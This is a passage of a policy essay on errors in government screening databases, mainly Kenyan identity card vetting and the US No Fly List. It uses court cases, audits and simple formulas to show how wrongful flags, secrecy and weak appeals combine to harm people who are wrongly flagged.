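Blocking people in the refugee database also does not address every route to a fraudulent card. *Sale of IDs to foreigners is an assault on Kenya's sovereignty*, by Kagonye, reports that the Kenyan academic Peter Kagwanja condemned the sale of cards to foreigners from government offices in 2026. A corrupt official who sells a card can presumably also ignore a match in the database. In November 2024 Mwasaru's predecessor, John Burugu, raised doubts about the database itself, saying the government "cannot fully confirm" that UNHCR's numbers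 represented the actual refugee population.

The region's history makes long delays harder to defend. Extra checks on people in northern Kenya date from a separatist rebellion in the 1960s, according to The Standard's *Citizenship for sale*. President William Ruto has ordered an end to them, but herding communities in Kilifi County complained in 2026 that officials were still vetting them strictly (Okwembah, *Pastoralist communities in Kilifi decry discrimination in issuance of IDs*).

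Officials could have met a deadline of, say, six months without approving doubtful claims. They could have given each applicant a hearing and a written decision, and refused those who could not show a Kenyan parent. Applicants refused in writing would at least have had reasons to challenge in court. While they waited for a decision, a temporary document could have let applicants pass checkpoints and sit exams without giving them a passport or the right to vote.

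The treatment of the Uleh family suggests that the refusals were not a careful security measure. Uleh's youngest son used his parents' identity cards to obtain his own, and he joined the military in August 2023. Two months later officials told Uleh that his card was invalid, and they took 22 months to issue another. Any serious doubt about the father's nationality would have applied to the son too.

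## Secret watchlists: the American No Fly List

Some Kenyans could find out whether they were in the refugee database only by pretending to have lost their identity cards. The US government deliberately keeps people in similar doubt about its terrorist watchlist. Its general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that a person is on the watchlist, so most people on it are not told that they are listed or why. The No Fly List is the part of the watchlist that bars people from boarding aircraft.

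### How a name gets on the list

The government set up the watchlist after the September 11, 2001, attacks so that agencies could share what they knew about suspected terrorists. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, maintains the list. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how a name gets on it.

1. An intelligence or federal law enforcement agency nominates a person.
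2. If the case involves international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center stores the evidence in a classified database called TIDE. The FBI alone handles purely domestic cases.
3. The screening center accepts or rejects the nomination.
4. It sends the person's identifying details, without the evidence, to the agencies that screen people.

The standard for nominating someone is reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that, with sensible inferences, point to involvement in terrorism. American police need the same level of suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street. It is lower than the probable cause that immigration officers need to hold someone on a detainer. The executive branch adopted the standard, and no judge approves a nomination.

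| Part of the watchlist | Who goes on it | Possible effects on citizens and permanent residents |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Suspects who also threaten an aircraft, the country or a US government facility abroad, or who are capable of violent terrorism and pose a threat of it | No flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | Other suspects; the Selectee List has additional, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
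| Other known or suspected terrorists | Suspects who do not qualify for the lists above | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Exceptions | People below the standard who have a connection to a suspect | Loss of fast-track airport screening, or stricter immigration checks |

People make the nominations, and software then matches records. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares passengers' details with the lists before flights. When a visa officer, border officer or local police officer finds a possible match, the screening center checks whether it is the right person. The FBI tells local police to approach the person with caution and not to reveal that the person may be on the watchlist. In half of GAO's interviews with law enforcement agencies, interviewees said officers may not always know how to respond to an alert.

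The watchlist grew from about 120,000 names to about two million by 2023, according to Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023). The vast majority are foreigners with no known connection to the United States. In January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, published a study that counted more than a million people on the list, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The board explained that figures like two million are totals of records, not people.

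Documents leaked to The Intercept (2014) put the No Fly List at 47,000 people, more than ten times as many as when President Obama took office. The same documents put the whole watchlist at 680,000 people and described over 40% of them as having no recognized terrorist group affiliation. Having no known affiliation does not prove innocence, since some attackers act alone.

### Rahinah Ibrahim and the wrong boxes

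In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect completing a doctorate at Stanford University, for the watchlist. The nomination form listed six databases, with instructions to tick those she should *not* be in. Kelley ticked the four he wanted her in and left two blank, including the No Fly List. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had filled in the form "exactly the opposite way from the instructions" (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief*, 2014).

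Why Kelley nominated her at all is still unclear. His squad was running a mosque outreach program at the time, and he interviewed her that December about her research, her husband and her involvement in the Muslim community. The trial judge, William Alsup, thought it plausible that the FBI had interviewed her because of her origins and religion, but he did not need to decide this.

On January 2, 2005, Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her 14-year-old daughter to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her the government had taken her off the list. She flew the next day and later went home to Malaysia.

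By then the nomination had reached the State Department. On January 3, an official there wrote that he had a stack of visa cases based on entries from the same FBI file, with "virtually no derogatory information" in them. He had no time to ask the agent in each case, so he decided that an investigation was enough reason to revoke a visa. Ibrahim's case was in the stack. A colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa. In March, airline staff in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board a flight back to the United States.

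This second harm happened because another office treated Kelley's suspicion as a finding. His wrong ticks did not cause it, since he had meant to put her in the visa database. Taking her name off the No Fly List did not change the visa record. In December 2005 officials removed her from the Selectee List, but around the same time they added her to databases shared with Canada and Australia, and never explained why.

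Ibrahim sent the TSA a complaint form in March 2005. The agency replied almost a year later that it had corrected any records that needed correcting, but it did not tell her whether she was on a list. By then she had sued. The government got the case dismissed twice, and she won both appeals. The government then resisted handing over documents until Alsup ordered it to in April 2013. The next month, more than seven years into the lawsuit, her lawyers learned that officials had put her on the No Fly List by mistake. Kelley first learned of his error when they questioned him under oath that September.

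At the trial that December, the government conceded that Ibrahim had never been a threat. Its records had shown as early as February 2006 that she had no connection to terrorism. Alsup ordered officials to remove the mistaken entry from every database and to tell her she was no longer on the No Fly List. Her lawyers had spent $3.8 million worth of time on the case, according to LexisNexis' *DOJ Cries 'Terror' in Visa Lawsuit to Cover Up FBI Blunder* (2014).

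Ibrahim still could not return to the United States. In 2009 the government had put her back on the watchlist under a secret exception to the reasonable suspicion standard, and a consular officer had refused her a visa, writing "(Terrorist)" on the form. She remained on the watchlist ten years later, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision in *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*.

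### What the auditors found

The Justice Department's inspector general had already found that mistakes on the watchlist were common. In a 2007 follow-up audit of the screening center, his staff tested 105 records that had been through the center's routine quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38%. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 47%. Many of the errors were probably wrong or missing details, so 38% is not an estimate of how many people were wrongly listed. When the center reviewed the records of people who complained, it had to change or delete 45% of those records.

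The same audit found 20 records of known or suspected terrorists that had not reached the officers who screen people. A second audit, in 2009, found that FBI agents had failed to nominate a suspect they should have nominated in 32 of 216 terrorism investigations. They also acted late in 72% of the cases where they needed to remove someone. About 35% of 68,669 FBI entries rested on cases that no longer had a current terrorism designation. These records were out of date, like Ines Duarte's, but she could at least have found out what hers contained.

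Axios reports that the FBI now requires more identifying information for each entry and plans to remove older entries that fall short, though security officials said they lacked the staff to audit every file regularly. In March 2025, GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center start reviewing its nominations of citizens and permanent residents every year. This was one of 24 recommendations to seven agencies, which accepted all of them and had fully carried out one by August.

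### *Latif v. Holder*

Ibrahim had to sue because she learned nothing from the official complaints procedure. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security replaced it with the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). Staff at the screening center reviewed the existing records, sometimes without contacting the agency that had nominated the traveller, and the traveller received a letter that still did not disclose the result.

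In 2010, thirteen citizens and permanent residents whom airlines had turned away challenged this procedure in Oregon. The lead plaintiff, Ayman Latif, was a Marine Corps veteran stranded in Egypt. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown weighed the travellers' freedom and the risk of error against national security, and ruled that TRIP violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. She reasoned that being unable to fly abroad was a serious loss and that the low standard of suspicion made mistakes likely. Travellers who did not know the accusation could not produce evidence against it, so any court reviewing the listing later would see only the government's side.

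Brown required the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the No Fly List, give them reasons specific enough to answer, and consider the evidence they submitted in response. She accepted that the government might have to withhold some reasons in some cases, and suggested giving people an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the evidence.

That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. In 2015 it introduced a new procedure for citizens and permanent residents who have been refused boarding. The first letter now tells them whether they are on the No Fly List. If they are, they can ask for the reasons and submit evidence. The head of the TSA makes the final decision, which they can challenge in a federal appeals court. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld this procedure against a challenge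 by four of the original plaintiffs. The court held that the government could withhold some of its reasons and the classified evidence, and did not have to hold a hearing with witnesses.

The procedure doesn't cover foreigners such as Ibrahim. It also doesn't cover Americans on the Selectee List, who may be searched on every trip and never learn why.

### Who gets a correction

Citizens and permanent residents sent TRIP about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289, or 1.5%, involved the watchlist. Most of the others came from people with unrelated problems, such as random selection for a search. Secrecy affects them too, because the government will not normally tell worried travellers that they are not on the watchlist.

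| Outcome of the 289 inquiries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive list | 9 | 3% |

Excluding the 21 people who were never on the watchlist, officials removed 88 of 268, or about a third. This does not show that a third of all entries are wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to complain, and some entries may have been justified when agents made them. Still, a third is a lot for reviews that relied mainly on the government's own records. If the board's figure of 6,000 is roughly right, fewer than one in twenty Americans on the watchlist asked for a review in that period.

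Only nine people used the procedure that grew out of *Latif* to ask why they were on the No Fly List. By the end of the period, officials had moved one of them to a less restrictive list, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed to the head of the TSA and lost. GAO found no overall deadlines for deciding these cases and recommended setting some.

People who were only mistaken for a suspect have an easier remedy. The TSA puts them on a "Cleared List" and gives them a number to enter when they book a flight, and border officials can add an instruction not to stop them again.

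### *FBI v. Fikre*

The government reviews some entries faster when a person sues. Under an informal policy that GAO describes, if someone who has already complained to TRIP about the watchlist sues, the agencies concerned have ten days to send the screening center any new information. The person may then come off the watchlist. Removal helps the plaintiff, but it also lets the government argue that the case is moot, meaning that the court has nothing left to decide.

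Yonas Fikre is an American citizen from Portland, Oregon. According to his complaint, FBI agents met him at the US embassy in Sudan in 2010, told him he was on the No Fly List, and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused. He says the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. He returned home in 2015 on a private jet. The government took him off the list in 2016, during his lawsuit, and an official declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information".

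In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let Yonas Fikre's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List continue. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume before a court can dismiss the case as moot. The government's declaration did not rule out listing Fikre again if he repeated his past actions, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. In a concurring opinion, Justice Samuel Alito added that the government does not necessarily have to show a court classified material to prove that a case is moot.

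Ibrahim's history supports the Court's caution. While her lawsuit was under way, the government took her off the watchlist in September 2006, put her back in March 2007, removed her again that May, and returned her to it in 2009.

### The case for secrecy

Suppose a terrorist group has ten recruits and the FBI has identified four of them. If anyone could find out whether he was on the watchlist, the group would learn which six to send. The government could not tell innocent people that they are not listed without telling those six as well. A suspect who learns that he is listed may destroy evidence or change how he communicates. Explaining why someone is listed can be even more dangerous. If three people attended a meeting, a letter that mentions it may expose the informant among them. Foreign governments may also stop sharing intelligence if American courts disclose it.

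A higher standard of proof, or a hearing before every listing, could leave more terrorists off the No Fly List, and missing one can be catastrophic. On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned American officials about him, and he was in TIDE, the government's central database of known and suspected international terrorists, but not on the No Fly List.

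These arguments are strong for the watchlist as a whole but weaker for the No Fly List. People on it find out when they try to fly, and a group can test its recruits by buying them tickets. Secrecy is more useful for the Selectee List, because passengers who get an extra search cannot tell whether it was random. The government has also failed to keep the No Fly List itself secret. In January 2023 The Daily Dot reported that a regional airline had left a 2019 copy on an unsecured server.

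Secrecy can also protect officials from embarrassment. In Ibrahim's case, Alsup accepted the government's state secrets claim for nearly all the classified documents but rejected its other confidentiality claims for most of the remaining documents. Her lawyers proved the mistake without any classified information coming up at the trial.

### Summaries, cleared lawyers and judges

An unclassified summary helps only if it is specific. Someone accused of "associating with extremists" can do little except deny it, but if the summary names a meeting in a certain city in March 2009, he may be able to show that he was elsewhere. Under a 1980 law, judges in American criminal cases can already let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to defend himself.

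Where even a summary would reveal too much, a lawyer with security clearance can read the evidence. The lawyer can spot contradictions and weak sources but cannot ask the client about the evidence, even though the client may be the only person who knows, for example, that the man in a photograph is his cousin. Ibrahim's lawyers obtained clearance for sensitive security information but never applied for access to classified material, and the government allowed only them to see many of its answers. British courts have had the same problem with "special advocates", who see secret evidence on a person's behalf and generally may not discuss it with him afterwards. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under anti-terrorism control orders must still be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates.

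A judge can also read the evidence privately, as Alsup did, but hears only the government's explanation of it. An appeals court reviewing a No Fly decision must accept the TSA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. Since the list itself requires only reasonable suspicion, the government does not have to show much. A judge might not have learned from documents alone that Kelley had meant to tick the opposite boxes. He admitted it when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath, but the current procedure gives people on the No Fly List no right to question officials that way.

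## How error, secrecy and weak appeals compound

Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers litigated for more than seven years before learning that an FBI agent had misread a form. The mistake was easy to correct once somebody looked for it, but the government kept it secret and its complaints procedure gave her no reasons she could contest. The other six cases also combine wrong records, hidden reasons and weak appeals, to different degrees. The British row of the table covers only the child benefit scheme.

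| Case | What the error was | Who had to produce proof | Notice before the adverse action? | How long correction took | Was the error rate measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVE voter checks | Out-of-date citizenship entries | Voter | Yes in Texas, no in Missouri | About two months in Missouri, up to ten in Texas | Partly: 21% of flags known to be wrong in Texas |
| E-Verify | Out-of-date citizenship entries, changed names, late arrival data | Worker | Yes, if the employer passed it on | Ten federal workdays by rule, almost seven months at worst | Yes: about 6% of final results wrong in 2009 |
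| ICE detainers | Incomplete status records, confusion with another person | ICE in law, the prisoner in practice | No | From hours to 1,273 days | Only a minimum: about one detainer in 800 |
| Mobile Fortify | Face matched to the wrong person | Person stopped | No | Unknown | No |
| Child benefit | Missing records of return journeys | Claimant | No | Weeks to months | Yes: 61% of suspensions wrong |
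| Kenyan identity cards | Citizens recorded as refugees | Applicant | No | Years, even after official clearance | No: the estimate of 40,000 has no published basis |
| No Fly List | Mistaken or outdated nominations | Listed person | No | About nine years for Ibrahim | Partly: faults in 38% of records sampled in 2007 |

In every case the individual ended up having to produce the evidence, even where the law puts that burden on the state. Only Texas and E-Verify gave people notice before acting, and E-Verify relied on employers to pass it on. Protection did not increase with the severity of the action. A worker who contests a mismatch keeps her job in the meantime, while a citizen held on a detainer has to contest it from a cell. Officials have a good reason not to warn a suspect before an arrest, since the suspect could flee, but that reason no longer applies once the person is in custody.

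### From 1,000 wrongful flags to 568 sanctions

Suppose that a system wrongly flags F people. Notice reaches a share n of them, a share c of those people contest the flag, and a share s of the contests succeed in time. If the office takes action against everyone else, then

people wrongly sanctioned = F × (1 − n × c × s)

With invented figures of F = 1,000, n = 0.8, c = 0.6 and s = 0.9, notice reaches 800 people, 480 of them contest the flag, and 432 succeed. The office wrongly sanctions the other 568 of the 1,000, even though no single step looks scandalous.

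If each share falls by a quarter, to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.675, notice reaches 600 people, 270 contest, about 182 succeed, and the office wrongly sanctions about 818. Successful contests fall by 58% because the three cuts multiply (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42).

One defect can plausibly lower all three shares at once. If a letter mentions only "information received", as Ines Duarte's did, some people will take it for a scam, others will not see what there is to contest, and some who do contest will send the wrong document. Texas requires counties to write to flagged voters (Marfa Public Radio, 2025), but such a requirement does not determine n, which counts the people who actually learn of the flag.

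Changing one part of the formula at a time shows how much each improvement would achieve. If notice reached everyone, the office would still wrongly sanction 460 people. If everyone who received notice contested, the number would fall to 280, and if every contest succeeded, it would fall only to 520. Halving the number of wrongful flags would reduce it to 284. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research and regulation concentrate on opacity, where people do not know the reason for a decision, and neglect other barriers such as missing evidence, unclear standards, weak remedies and the lack of anywhere to appeal. The 460 wrongful sanctions that would remain even if everyone received notice support that argument, although a clear explanation would probably raise c and s as well as n.

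The formula fits Texas and E-Verify best, because both gave people time to respond before acting. HMRC stopped child benefit before claimants could respond, so all 14,400 eligible claimants temporarily lost money, and the strength of the appeal process affected only how long the harm lasted.

In Kenya, people whom vetting committees had cleared could still wait years for their identity cards. The share s therefore has to count only people whose problem an office has fixed, and they may be far fewer than those who received a favourable decision.

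### Why weak appeals make a system look accurate

Offices often count an error only when somebody contests a flag and wins. The error rate they see is then n × c × s times the real one. Suppose the 1,000 wrongful flags came from checks on 100,000 lawful people, a real error rate of 1%. The office would record 432 errors, a rate of 0.43%, in the first example and 182, or 0.18%, in the second. In the second example its records would be no more accurate and it would have sanctioned 250 more innocent people, but an official could present the lower rate as progress without saying anything false.

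E-Verify is the best place to test this because Westat put figures on both notice and correction. It assumed that employers told 70% of wrongly flagged workers about the flag and that 92% of those told got it corrected. On those assumptions, the official rate counted only about two-thirds of wrongful flags. If employers had told 50%, the official rate for 2009 would have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.2%, while the number of lawful workers with a wrong final result would have risen from about 12,000 to about 18,000.

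A fall in the official rate is therefore ambiguous. The halving between 2010 and 2017 was probably real, though, because weaker notice could explain all of it only if the share of lawful workers who contested successfully had also halved. The government had also made contesting easier. According to USCIS, it introduced a service in 2011 that lets workers check their own records before starting a job, and later added emails that tell workers directly about a mismatch if they have given an address.

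But the official rate gives very little information about flags that nobody contests. Workers left more than 80% of mismatches uncontested in both 2011 and 2012, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2019). More recent figures from NumbersUSA show that 0.17% of cases end in clearance after a mismatch, 0.011% of employees contest and lose, and 1.51% of cases remain unresolved, mostly because the worker never responds. About 94% of those who contested therefore won, but that is weak evidence about the workers who never responded.

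Estimates based on the official rate have the same weakness. The National Immigration Forum (2019) notes that USCIS has left the share of wrong final results out of its performance reports since 2009. The Forum instead cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that 0.03% of all queries in 2016 ended in a wrong final result. Cato inferred this from the official rate of wrongful flags, assuming that the two rates move together. But if employers told fewer workers about their flags, the official rate would fall, and Cato's estimate with it, while wrong final results rose.

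USCIS does not count a flag as an error when a worker successfully contests it, because E-Verify correctly reported that two records disagreed. This describes the software fairly, but as a measure of accuracy it gives workers no way to reveal a mistake, since a successful contest only confirms that there was a mismatch to resolve.

The agency reported 98% accuracy for SAVE for 2025, down from 99%, but The Washington Times reports that this is how often its employees got the right answer in manual checks. Staff perform those checks when SAVE's records conflict with a person's claim to be a citizen, so the figure does not measure how many citizens the automated search flags.

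The Texas voter checks show that the known error rate can change a lot while the actual rate stays the same. In Travis County, the number of flagged voters known to be citizens rose from 11 to 65 because officials had better information from the state's files, not because the list had changed. Kristin Miles, the president of the Texas association of county election officials, told the San Antonio Current that nobody had an exact statewide count of the citizens whose registrations the counties had cancelled.

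HMRC's scheme has the highest error rate in the table partly because its errors were easy to see. Families notice when payments stop, and HMRC had to record an outcome for each case. No comparable figure exists for Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app, so ranking these systems by known errors would make it look like one of the safest.

Visible errors also give an office a reason to repair its system. HMRC now lets families keep their payments while they answer its questions, and E-Verify began searching naturalization records after evaluations had measured its errors. ICE did not count the U.S. citizens it detained, and told auditors that Congress had not required it to. Where few errors come to light, the same faulty records are likely to cause more wrongful flags the next year.

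Counting successful contests can occasionally exaggerate the error rate, because some people clear a flag when they shouldn't, such as an unauthorized worker using a citizen's identity, or a claimant abroad who tells HMRC by telephone that she lives in Britain. Some offices also find errors without waiting for complaints. The inspector general who audited the Social Security file and HMRC, in its pilot, both used random samples, so neither result depended on who contested.

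### One record in several systems

The formula covers one flag at one office, but several offices can act on the same wrong record. Suppose three offices use the record, and at each one a person has the 43% chance from the first example of clearing it in time. The chance of getting past all three without a wrongful sanction is 0.432 × 0.432 × 0.432, or about 8%. That figure is too low for people who keep their papers after the first contest and know what to do next time, but it may be about right for people who never hear from any of the offices.

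How long an error lasts depends partly on whether a system queries a record or copies it. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) explains that SAVE has no status records of its own. Once the source agency corrects an entry, the next search should therefore return the right answer. A copy, such as Ibrahim's entry in the databases shared with Canada and Australia, has to be corrected separately.

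The federal government is also using SAVE's results more widely. By March 2026 it had referred more than 20,000 names to Homeland Security's investigators, The Washington Times reported. If a fifth were citizens, as in the checked flags from Texas, that would be about 4,000 people, though nobody has published the real share. NPR reports that the administration can use SAVE to compile lists of the adult citizens in each state. A citizen missing from such a list might receive no letter to contest, because no office has yet acted against her.

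Database flags can also be counted in official statistics. In July 2026 the department announced that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Most of them had applied to register but were still in "pending" status and had never been on the rolls, according to Groves (2026), in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*. People can contest a cancelled registration, but they have no procedure for getting themselves removed from a total announced in a speech.

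### Why the same people keep getting flagged

Errors fall mostly on people whose histories do not match the way agencies keep records. These include naturalized citizens whose status changed after they received a Social Security number, families in Northern Ireland who fly home through another country's airport, and Kenyan Somalis who once registered for food in a refugee camp. USCIS describes naturalized citizens as "especially prone" to wrongful flags in E-Verify. The Washington Times reports that the most common errors in SAVE's manual checks involve citizens born abroad who never obtained an official record of their citizenship, and children who became citizens through a parent.

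People with long, compound or changed names face a similar problem. Westat found that few of the federal forms behind E-Verify had enough room for long or compound names, and the databases cut off whatever did not fit. A permanent resident card might shorten "Maria" to "Ma", and the employers' manual had no instructions for workers with only one name. Replacing an immigration document after a name change cost between $330 and $460, which discouraged people from reporting the change. USCIS has since added space for complex surnames to the form that new employees complete.

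These difficulties make some kinds of flag much weaker evidence than others, though employers saw the same final result in every case. Westat estimated that name mismatches with the Social Security file caused 33% of final rejections of lawful workers, but only 7% of those of unauthorized workers. Applied to the 2009 totals, those shares give about 3,900 wrong rejections and 12,500 correct ones, so almost a quarter of the workers rejected for this reason were entitled to work. For unconfirmed citizenship, the share was about one in six. Apart from the four reasons that produced most of the errors, only about 2% of final rejections were wrong.

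Westat considered it impractical to aim for equal error rates among citizens and noncitizens, because noncitizens may change status several times and each change has to reach several databases. That explanation is reasonable for students and temporary workers but weaker for naturalized citizens, who change status once and keep the new one.

### The body that supplies data and the body that acts on it

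In most of the cases, one body kept the records and another acted on them. The record keeper knew how reliable the data were but did not see what happened to the people flagged. The body that acted dealt with those people, often without knowing how far to trust the data. When a flagged person won a challenge, it was usually against the body that acted, and the record keeper might never hear about it.

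Complaints can pass between the two bodies without helping the people affected. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that staff of the Texas secretary of state met Homeland Security officials in March 2026, apparently to discuss the doubts about SAVE's data that the secretary raised in a letter the next month. It also reported that by late May some counties had removed voters who did not answer the counties' letters.

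SAVE often prompts benefits agencies to request additional verification before deciding, but agencies sometimes skip this step. GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* tracked the yearly rate at which they did so. An applicant could then lose a benefit because of a provisional answer that SAVE had marked as incomplete.

The division also makes the error harder to find. E-Verify searches records kept by the State Department, the Justice Department and three parts of Homeland Security, each with its own priorities. GAO found that workers had limited ways to learn which Homeland Security record had caused a mismatch or how to correct it, and had to resort to methods such as Privacy Act requests. A worker with ten federal workdays to save her job could easily run out of time before learning which agency to ask.

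Merging everything into one database would not necessarily be better. In 1994 a federal commission recommended a single database for checking workers, but the agencies never built it. Records are kept apart partly to limit what the government can do with them. Nickhel Sus, a lawyer for opponents of the new SAVE, told The Washington Times, "People don't want a national citizenship database." A second body can also catch the first one's mistakes, as Missouri's county clerks did, but only if it is willing to use its own evidence, and the Florida jail that held Peter Sean Brown was unwilling to do so.

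### Are the numbers too small to matter?

Defenders of these systems can say that they answer tens of millions of queries and make few known mistakes. This defence largely holds even after allowing for hidden errors. In Texas, SAVE wrongly flagged about 2,600 people, or one voter in 6,900, even if every flagged voter whom officials have neither cleared nor referred for investigation is a citizen. HMRC wrongly suspended payments to about 0.2% of the families who receive child benefit. ICE deported 70 potential citizens in about five and a half years, compared with more than 1.3 million other people. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would still be a small share of deportations. Most people who pass through these checks benefit from a quick answer or never notice them.

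Small numbers also make the remedy easier, however, because an office has to recheck only the people it flags, not everyone it screens. The fewer people it flags, the less excuse it has for acting without rechecking them. Texas flagged 2,724 voters in 254 counties, an average of about 11 per county, and rechecking the licence files would have spared hundreds of citizens a demand for documents.

The cost is higher in other systems. E-Verify leaves roughly 650,000 workers a year without confirmation, and HMRC dropped its early payroll check partly because it did not have enough experienced staff. A legislator might reasonably accept some wrongful flags there to keep the system affordable. But someone still has to do the work the office avoids. In HMRC's case it fell to families, who had to gather school letters and bank statements while their payments were stopped.

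An average also gives equal weight to a citizen whom a clerk clears in five minutes and a citizen deported to a country she barely knows, though no number of correct deportations makes up for hers. The comparison with lawful use is most persuasive for the No Fly List, where failing to stop one passenger could kill hundreds. That danger can justify keeping someone off a plane on a suspicion that later proves wrong, but not leaving the suspicion in place for years after the evidence has gone, as happened to Ibrahim.

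## What the law requires when a person is flagged

Several bodies of law give a flagged person rights against the state, each under different conditions. Some apply when the government takes away something of value or when agencies compare records for certain purposes. Others apply only when a computer decides without human involvement or when the software counts as AI. Most of these laws do not cover Ines Duarte, whose county cancelled her registration over an old Social Security entry.

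### Due process in American courts

The US Constitution bars the federal and state governments from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts usually decide how much process the government owes by using the test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after reviewing his medical file, and it offered him a full hearing only afterwards. He argued that the hearing should have come first.

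The Supreme Court repeated an earlier holding that people must have a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". To decide what that requires in a particular case, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
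3. the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because a claimant who won the later hearing got all the withheld money back, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors.

In most of the American cases the private interest is strong because people could lose a vote, a job or their freedom. The risk of error is harder to settle because it depends on which error rate a judge uses. The lawyers in Eldridge's case put the share of decisions that officials later reversed at anywhere from 3.3%, counting all decisions, to 58.6%, counting only those that claimants had appealed. The same choice arises with SAVE's results in Texas, where the one-in-five figure fits the test better than the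 one-in-31,000 figure because it covers only the people the state acts against.

Judges weigh these factors without arithmetic, but a rough sum shows how they interact. An extra check is worth making if

cost of the check per flagged person < w × p × L

where w is the share of flags that are wrong, p is the chance that the check exposes a wrong flag, and L is the loss to a person wrongly sanctioned. Take w as 0.21, the known share in Texas, and suppose that p is 0.8 and L is $300. The state should then be willing to spend about $50 on each flagged voter, probably far more than it costs to open a driver's licence file. If only 1% of the flags were wrong, the figure would be $2.40.

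The weakness of this protection is that somebody has to sue before a judge applies the test. In *Latif v. Holder*, the judge ruled against the No Fly List's complaints procedure four years after the travellers filed their case. The Constitution also doesn't bind a private employer who hides an E-Verify mismatch from a worker. For arrests and detainers, courts mostly ask whether officers had probable cause instead.

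### Verification, notice and thirty days

In 1988 Congress added more specific rules for computer matches to the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals. Officials had compared the federal payroll with welfare rolls in 1977 to find government employees who were collecting benefits improperly, and agencies then ran many more such matches. According to *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), members of Congress worried that agencies would act against people based on inaccurate information.

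Under those provisions, now in the U.S. Code, an agency may not stop, reduce or finally refuse a federal benefit, or take other adverse action, because of a match until it has

1. independently verified the information;
2. sent the person a notice that states its findings and explains how to contest them;
3. waited until the program's deadline for a reply has passed, or 30 days if the program has none.

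Verification means investigating and confirming the specific information behind the action, so a clerk who only rereads the matched entry has probably not verified it. An agency's internal review board can waive this step for certain simple benefit data that the board has good reason to trust. Any agency can also act early if it decides that waiting might endanger public health or safety.

The provisions also bind the agency that supplies the data. It may not hand over records for a match if it has reason to believe that the recipient skips these steps, and its written agreement with the recipient must include any assessments of the records' accuracy. This is the best answer in American law to the problem of one office keeping the data while another acts on it. If an American agency had run HMRC's travel match on a federal benefit paid outside the tax system, it could not lawfully have stopped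 any payment before checking the case, writing to the family and waiting for an answer.

But the definition of a "matching program" is narrow. It covers comparisons used to decide who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover money paid under them, and comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records. On that wording, the provisions don't apply to most of the American database flags described so far.

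| American check | Do the matching provisions apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SAVE, for federal benefits | Probably | The match decides eligibility for a benefit |
| SAVE, for voter rolls | Apparently not | Registering to vote is not a benefit program |
| E-Verify, for private employers | Apparently not | The jobs are not federal |
| ICE detainers and Mobile Fortify | No | The purpose is immigration enforcement |
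| No Fly List | No | The purpose is security screening |

Ortiz adds that the provisions do not cover manual comparisons or matches with private companies' data. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies disagreed about the scope of the law, partly because the White House budget office had given them unclear guidance.

The Privacy Act also defines an "individual" as a citizen or permanent resident. A citizen whose record wrongly lists her as a foreign visitor has rights under the Act, but the error will make her appear ineligible to an official who consults the record.

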